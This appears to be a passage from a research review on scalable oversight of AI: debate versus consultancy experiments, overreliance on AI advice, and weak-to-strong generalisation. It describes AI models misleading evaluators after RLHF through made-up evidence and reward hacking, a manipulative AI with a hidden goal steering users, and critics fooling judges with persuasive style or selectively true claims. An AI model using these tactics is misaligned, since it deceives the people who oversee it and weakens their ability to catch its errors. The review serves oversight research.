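Hiding a text from the judge lets researchers imitate a gap in expertise while keeping an answer key. The debaters know something the judge cannot guess, and the judge starts with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A genuine quotation then gives the judge both new information and some proof. However, the debater's advantage in these experiments comes from having read the story. A debater whose advantage is better reasoning might be harder to judge, because a quotation cannot settle a dispute between experts who agree on every fact but disagree about what follows.

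The programmer is in a position closer to that of the judges in the 2022 experiments. The programmer can see all 1,400 lines but lacks the time and skill to check them. The quotation was the part that helped those judges, by showing them where to look.

### When the judge already has an opinion

People usually already have a view on a contested question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Mainstream judges did clearly better with debate, finishing at 71.1% compared with 55.9% for consultancy. Among sceptical judges the difference was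 smaller (69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy) and could have been chance.

The average for consultancy hides two large effects in opposite directions. Combining the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report gives these figures:

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |
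| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |

A lone consultant therefore helps judges more than a debate does when the consultant is right, but seriously harms their judgment when it is wrong. Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it.

The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Most people consult an AI that is right more often than that. If judges reacted as they did in this experiment, they would be more accurate overall with a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time than with a debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would reach 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for debate, but they would still be right on only 37% of the claims the consultant got wrong. That 37% might well be lower in practice, because people would learn to trust such a reliable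 adviser. So whether debate or consultancy does better depends on whether one counts all verdicts or only those where the consultant is wrong.

### Debate with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people that used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The judges were members of the public with no particular expertise, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each person took part in only one session.

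The researchers wanted about half of the judges to start out mistaken, so that they could count both how many switched to the right answer after reading a debate and how many switched to the wrong one. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to do so reliably. If one belief was too common in a group, a script removed some of those responses at random. The remaining judges then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The judges rated their confidence, read a three-round debate between the two statements, and chose again.

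Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Because the group started below 50%, even random changes of mind would have improved its score a little. If correctness had made no difference to who switched, about 14 of these 23 people would have moved to the right answer, compared with the 19 who did.

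Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among its 80 judges, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The people who read debates also became more confident, from 58 to 68, but they became more accurate too.

The debate group ended only nine points above the consultancy group, and with so few people, chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence for debate comes mostly from the changes within each group, and the two groups started ten points apart. The researchers had balanced people's general beliefs, but this did not balance their answers to the specific questions, because the two matched only about two-thirds of the time. Because the researchers chose the mix of beliefs, 57.6% is not an estimate of how often people would be right in ordinary use. Those who began with the mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%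 but still did worse than random guessing.

The two conditions also differed in format, because consultancy judges questioned the AI live, while debate judges read a finished transcript. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without checks by subject experts. They also required the dishonest debater to defend the false general belief throughout, which may have made its job unusually hard. In one debate, the honest side pointed to Concorde, an airliner that began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other side had to reply that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A false claim about which clock line 212 uses would be much harder to spot.

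Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. They may have learned something general, but a result this close to 50% could also be due to chance.

### Votes, confidence and AI judges

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining judges. After the experiments, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and compared each group's majority answer before and after the debate. The share of correct majority answers rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

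Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. If each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p).

In the experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of people were right after the debate. From that figure, the formula predicts that majorities would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what majority voting achieved. The formula also predicts that voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong. Judges who are right 44% of the time would produce majorities that are right 41% of the time, so voting is a poor remedy for a misconception that most of the judges share.

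Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Before the discussion, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Across the pooled judgements, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, though only 28% of judgements reached that level.

AI judges gained less than human judges from the same debates, and some became less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than the human judges because it was much more accurate than they were before the debates. Most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so they had little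 to learn from the debates.

The researchers created AI judges with mistaken beliefs by instructing models to hold them. After reading the debates, Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions conflicted, since the researchers asked each model to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its mistaken belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about whether a less capable AI can oversee a stronger one.

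### When assistance spreads the AI's errors

Also in October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a much larger study of people working with AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer as the group's verdict.

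Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. No AI criticized the proposed answers in either of the assisted groups.

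Judged by overall accuracy, the help made little difference. Groups were right on 62.5% of items unaided, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But Shi and colleagues also compared each verdict with the answer the model gave when working alone. They defined two measures:

opportunity = probability that the person is right and the AI is wrong

risk = probability that the person is wrong and the AI is right.

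Opportunity is the share of items on which a person could correct the AI, and risk is the share on which the person would replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one. Opportunity equals the AI's error rate multiplied by people's accuracy on the items it got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and unaided groups got 36.7% of those right, so the opportunity was 12.7%. The risk was 15.5%.

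With Sonnet's candidate answers, groups' accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's subtasks, their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided groups got about 500 of them right, and groups with Sonnet's help got about 280. On the items Sonnet had answered correctly, assisted groups gained about 190 correct answers, which nearly offset the loss, so overall accuracy barely changed.

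For safety, accuracy on the AI's errors matters more than average accuracy. The programmer's review of a login change protects the company only when the change is flawed and the programmer stops it. A reviewer who always accepted Sonnet's answer would be right on 65.3% of these items, more often than the unaided groups, but would never catch a mistake. Someone who contradicted the AI on every yes-or-no question would catch all its errors but also reject all its correct answers, so opportunity has to be read together with risk.

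The loss also appeared on tasks directly about safety. Unaided groups recognised unsafe robot plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for groups given Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for groups given Gemini's subtasks. These percentages are less certain than the number of plans suggests, because all the unaided judgements on the robot tasks came from just 11 people.

People still followed the model when it offered alternatives. On the deception items, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer chose the right one, although they couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. Its reasons alone may have steered them.

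One item shows how this could happen. A user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic, and the assistant chose one that made sense only if the user was male. When it was then asked about the user's gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three unaided judges called this deceptive. Sonnet's main candidate said the reply was truthful, while another pointed out the earlier assumption. Two of the three assisted judges accepted the main candidate. Shi and colleagues picked this case from those where help had the largest effects, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

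The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and had no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they had copied its judgement. A less careful group would probably have done worse on all items. On some factual tasks, the models working alone could search the web but the assistants could not, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer the researchers used for comparison.

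A company might try to avoid the problem by collecting unaided human answers and using them only where the AI is likely to be wrong. With Sonnet, a perfect selector would be right on 78.0% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. The people often had knowledge the AI lacked, but the selection rules couldn't identify those cases.

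### Does opposition explain the difference?

People may need an AI that attacks proposed answers. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, every false argument met a reply, whereas nobody challenged the assistants' suggestions in the study by Shi and colleagues. The damage done by lone consultants in the COVID-19 experiment is also consistent with this.

But one of the debaters always argued for the truth, and Claude Opus 4.5 could probably identify which one. A real critic may lack that advantage. In the other study, the items that matter most are those the AI got wrong. A critic built from the same model might make the same error and have no good objection. It might also attack the answer and persuade the judge to choose a different wrong one.

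The debate judges had also committed to an answer before they saw any argument. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this with AI assistance, and also showing people evidence without a verdict. Committing first did not by itself make the consultancy judges more accurate, but it might still make people less likely to copy an AI's mistakes.

The 2022 reading experiments are some evidence that opposition isn't the full explanation. The arguments in the first experiment were similar to Sonnet's candidate answers, which came with reasons that didn't respond to each other. The second experiment added rebuttals, and people still did no better. However, those judges could consult the story, and each side could reply only once.

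A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups and use the same AI and the same questions for all of them, including many questions the AI gets wrong. Everyone would answer first and then see the AI's answer and reasons. The first group would see nothing more. The second would also read a further argument for the AI's answer, the third an equally long attack on it by a critic that doesn't know the correct answer, and the fourth the same attack followed by the AI's reply. If the third group corrected more of the AI's errors than the second, the extra text alone could not explain the difference. The third group's errors on questions the AI got right would show how much the attacks mislead people when the AI is right, and the fourth group would show whether letting the AI reply reduces that effect.

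The test doesn't need to be very large. If an attack made as much difference as the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect with about 120 of the AI's errors judged in each condition. At Sonnet's error rate, getting that many errors would take about 350 items.

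## How do wrong but persuasive arguments win?

A critic's attack on a right answer can persuade people, as can a defence of a wrong one. If a critic blames line 340 when the fault is on line 212, the programmer may believe it because the report is long and full of security jargon. They may also treat its explanation as a reason not to check. Or the report may contain only true statements, chosen so that the programmer looks in the wrong place. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. A critic might also learn to do this in training.

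### Persuaded by style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues changed how one side of a debate argued but not the facts of the case. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that person guilty. Both models had to keep to the facts of the story, and each gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate.

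The researchers then created new debates by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal with one of four tactics. Some versions kept returning to the opening facts to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. Others relied on a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma, used legal or forensic jargon, or were unnecessarily long. The culprit's accuser used each tactic in half of its debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one.

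The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a tactic and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The 8.6 points are about half of that gap, which is roughly the effect of using a tactic compared with a debate in which neither side uses one. The estimates for the separate tactics were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 74 people saw each tactic, and each of these effects, taken alone, could be due to chance.

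The researchers had also screened the debates by showing each one to six AI judges and keeping it only if the tactic changed at least one verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of unscreened jargon. But a debater trained to win over an AI judge would be selected in a similar way, so the screened figure may be more relevant to an adversary.

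A minority of the judges seemed to resist the tactics. Of the 297 people who read a debate with a tactic in it, 88 later identified the side that had used it. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. Differences between the stories could partly explain this gap, since some may have contained more telling physical evidence.

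Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in every version, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the second pair may have been harder. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing.

### Trusting an explanation instead of checking it

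Research on AI explanations found a similar problem years earlier. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

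A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found only part of this pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper cautions that these results don't show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. People who became slightly more willing to accept all advice would produce similar numbers.

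According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can reduce blind acceptance of advice if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Length alone doesn't do this. In a study described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. A failing test makes a critic's report easier to check, whereas several paragraphs of fluent explanation may only make checking feel unnecessary.

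People can also check an answer and still be misled. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support, although non-experts researching surgery or evidence law could easily miss the relevant fact.

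Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it were right 74% of the time, and accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

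Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which could explain some of the difference. The pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. That strategy beats either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it catches none of the model's errors on questions the person can't answer.

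### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known evidence that ordinary training can make wrong answers more persuasive comes from 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues. People accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained on human approval, and this happened with all three rewards tested. When the reward came from a model of chatbot users' general preferences, acceptance of wrong answers about long passages rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them. The trained models picked out misleading fragments of the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also made up evidence that people found more believable than what the untrained models made up. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

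These results are now in some doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three rewards with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the cuts but kept their other changes, the model learned little and still showed no reward hacking, so the original result may also depend on the older model or its instructions.

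*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that many companies cut long inputs short in training, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates a reviewer who has no time to read it. This fairly describes some reviewers, but the original paper presented its training as standard and did not mention these conditions.

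The critics did not repeat the experiments with people or the programming experiment, where the training had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. The evaluators really were misled more often, but it is unclear how readily normal training produces models that mislead them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these misled people far less often. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since both sets of results suggest that the danger is greatest when whoever supplies the reward cannot tell whether an answer is true.

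### More claims than anyone can check

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion by conversational AI. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, with no opponent arguing back. Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, but the study also measured how accurate the AI's claims were. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

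The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but the conversations with the most claims tended to be less accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That is about nine or ten false claims per conversation instead of about two.

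The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole experiment, false claims did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

A judge with time to check three of those 25 claims would have roughly a four-in-five chance of finding a false one, which is partly reassuring. But an adversary that expects to be checked could drop the false claims and probably lose little of its influence.

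### Misled by true statements

Suppose the code around line 900 has twenty tests, ten of which fail. The critic reports the fault on line 212 and adds, truthfully, that three tests of the code around line 900 pass. The programmer believes that sound code passes 90% of its tests and faulty code 50%, and at first considers the two equally likely. If the critic had picked the three tests at random, the chance that the code is sound would rise to

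0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 85%.

The critic could have found three passing tests whether or not the code had a bug, so its report should leave the programmer's estimate at 50%. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because every statement is accurate. The programmer has to ask how the critic chose what to report.

An opponent can help by citing the ten failures, but it has a reason to do so only if the code around line 900 is in dispute. Holland and colleagues warned that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a judge comes to believe. They based this warning on a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, in which the judge must tolerate small errors in a debater's estimates. The debater can therefore skew each estimate slightly to convey information about a matter outside the dispute. The amount may be tiny in any one round, but the total can grow in proportion to the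 number of rounds.

The analysis measures what the transcript could reveal. It involved no human judges or trained models, so it doesn't establish that a person would pick up the message or be harmed by it. The researchers propose looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the tactic they modelled. It wouldn't catch the critic that mentioned three passing tests, because each of that critic's statements was exactly right.

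### An AI adviser that watches for manipulation

One possible remedy is another AI that watches the conversation on the judge's behalf. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, call this a warden. It reads the exchange between a person and an AI and can privately warn the person, but it cannot block anything. In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and whether to give a coding agent access to their files. In two of the four, the AI they were talking to had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose a fund with high fees.

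The manipulative AI got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced the rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but by only 19 points in hiring, where the difference could be due to chance. In conversations with an honest AI, the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. In hiring, it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Wardens may therefore struggle with selective truth, where they would have to tell a fair choice of facts from an unfair one.

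Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the other AI is manipulative. If a successful manipulation and a lost good decision cost the same, then q, the share of manipulative conversations, must satisfy

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q),

which means that q must exceed about 20%. If a successful manipulation costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. An occasional warning about a harmless critic would cost a programmer much less than a backdoor in the login system, so the second figure is probably closer to that case.

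The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. In simulations with AI models in place of people, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. These wardens had an easier job than they might have in practice, because nobody had trained the manipulator to get past them. A warden's silence is also as hard to interpret as a critic's.

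### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Several judges may be harder to fool than one. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, majority votes by three people were more accurate than individual verdicts. But voting can also magnify a shared bias or misconception. Suppose each judge would be right 55% of the time after an ordinary debate, and the judges' errors are independent. A majority of three would then be right 57.5% of the time. A tactic that lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, would lower the majority's by about 13 points, to 44.6%.

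Juries help more when their members have different weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tactic wins over 80% of the people who are susceptible to it and 30% of everyone else. A jury of three susceptible people would reach the wrong verdict 90% of the time, compared with 43% for a jury with only one susceptible member. For the login change, a company might therefore choose a security engineer, the programmer and someone who maintains the servers rather than three people from the same team. An adversary could respond by using several tactics at once, and some biases may be too common for any mix of jurors to avoid. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even trained courtroom judges are prone to anchoring.

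A larger jury is also more likely to include someone who notices the manipulation. About 30% of the judges in the detective debates identified the side that had used a tactic. At that rate, five independent jurors would include at least one such person 83% of the time. The other jurors would still have to recognise that this person was right. A juror guessing between two sides would be right half the time, so a single juror's accusation of bias deserves little weight without an example the others can examine.

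### Quoted evidence and narrower disputes

Requiring debaters to support their claims with verified quotations would have stopped the invented statistics in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but not the misleading fragments taken from real passages. In the detective debates, both sides already had to keep to the facts, and style still influenced the verdicts. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence for themselves from those that tell them how reliable the AI is. A quotation rule is the first kind, and it works only if people use the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess each side's evidence, logic and replies before they vote, similar to checklists researchers have proposed for courts. This is worth testing because judges who focused on physical evidence were highly accurate.

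Limiting the number of claims would also help, since a judge can check three claims properly but not 25. Cross-examination limits them the most, by reducing the dispute to a single claim. The programmer can test whether a login still works an hour after it should have expired, and the result won't depend on how long or technical the arguments are. A dispute about a suspect's motives can seldom be reduced to a claim that a judge can test like this.

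A narrow question protects less against claims that are true but selective, because someone has to choose the question. A critic can propose the test for line 212 to keep attention away from line 900, and win without saying anything false. The company could reduce this freedom by randomly selecting some of the lines to examine itself and requiring the critic to report every test it ran on them, including the ones that failed.

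## Can a weaker overseer get reliable results from a stronger model?

Narrowing a dispute to one claim helps only if the judge can check that claim. The programmer can run a test on line 212, but a critic that knows far more about security could raise objections the programmer cannot test or even follow. Researchers study this gap by using a small language model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the expert AI. The small model can be a judge, which reads the larger model's arguments and decides whether an answer is right, or a supervisor, which labels examples for the larger model's training. A company relies on both kinds of oversight if it trains its critic on people's ratings and then has other people read the critic's reports.

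### A weak judge reading a strong critic

In most of the experiments where debate worked well, the judge couldn't see the text in dispute. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy when the researchers randomly assigned which answer the consultant argued for. But when the judge could see the whole problem, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

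Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the model acted as the critic and said whether it agreed and why, without being assigned a side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check.

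The researchers scored the judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time but would score only 0.41, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions would be zero. The table shows how much debate improved the average score and how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, such as working through the problem.

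| Strong model and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
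| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more dependable. In the three pairs that benefited, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic had given them something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program failed.

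Two conditions held in all three of those pairs and failed in the other two. The critic told correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge did when reading the solution alone, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said instead of checking it, and it checked much less than when it had heard from only one side.

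The first condition requires more than checking being easier than doing. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, solving 60–74% of problems but scoring 76–91% as a checker. That advantage doesn't help a judge who can already check solutions as well as the model can. A company deciding whether to give its programmers an AI critic would therefore need to compare the critic's verdicts with the programmers' own, not just measure how well the critic writes code.

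Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the first critique. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap. One critique may be enough for a single verdict, although Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

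They also caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, we can't tell from the results whether either would be enough alone. More capable models may simply do better on both. The judges were also all AI models, and in Carro and colleagues' debates, some AI judges became less accurate where people improved.

The experiment also didn't include a dishonest critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with the critic's help was within three points of the critic's own score, which the judge could have matched exactly by copying the critic's verdicts. Checking the critic therefore added little to accuracy, but nobody had told this critic to mislead, and it argued for its own view. Checking would matter much more with a dishonest critic.

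### Asking the experts to settle it themselves

If a weak judge mostly ends up with the strong models' opinion, it might be better for the models to agree on one first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 hard multiple-choice questions that two strong models had answered differently, with one of them right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step they disagreed on, and could keep their answer or adopt the other's at each turn.

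Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1% of the time on average after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read each model's case separately, and 19.6% without help. Picking between the two models' answers by coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the debates did not help these judges choose between them.

The judges contributed very little to the better result. The models discussing the questions agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. With Gemma-3-4B as judge, accuracy was within four points of GPT-4o-mini's on every set of questions, so the outcome seems to have depended almost entirely on the models in the discussion. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, judges reached 67.6% accuracy after the discussion, slightly above the 64.9% from always accepting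 the better model's original answer. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they reached 56.5%, below the 64.4% from always accepting the better model's original answer. Discussion made that pair less reliable because the model with the right answer sometimes gave it up.

Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage when Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate. The researchers assume that the models reason honestly, and say that a dishonest model would undermine either method. But the judge would be worse off in a discussion that ends in agreement, because an honest model that has been persuaded to abandon the right answer no longer argues for it. If the author model and the critic settle their differences about line 900, the programmer loses the objection that might have prompted a closer look.

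### Training on a weaker model's labels

The other form of oversight happens earlier, when the strong model is trained on a weak supervisor's judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether the trained model would merely copy its supervisor. They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To see how well the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

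A student that outperforms its supervisor shows weak-to-strong generalisation. The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that recovered 80% of it would be right 84% of the time.

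When a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, stronger models closed almost none of the gap when trained by the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, stronger models closed only about 10% of the gap. This result is the most worrying for oversight, because developers use such predictions to train assistants, and a critic trained on people's ratings would depend on them too.

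Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can do better than the labels it learns from because its general training has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the labels only need to show it which task to perform. A model that writes complicated code probably has some information about whether that code follows instructions, even if its supervisor can't always tell.

A supervisor's mistakes can also be hard for a student model to learn. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule would mislabel "an incredible waste of time" as positive, but it correctly labels many sentences with similar meanings, such as "a horrible waste of an evening". If a student recognises the similarity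 and treats these sentences alike, copying the one mistake would make it mislabel many of the others. A student that only counts words can learn the rule itself and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, without generalising beyond the rule.

We have equally good reason to expect the student to copy its supervisor, since training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels. With unlimited examples, it would match them perfectly and recover none of the gap. In practice, when students were much stronger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell, even before they had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

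Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted its labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method gives more weight to the student's existing predictions, which is reasonable if the student merely knows more than its supervisor, but an odd choice for someone who doubts the student's motives.

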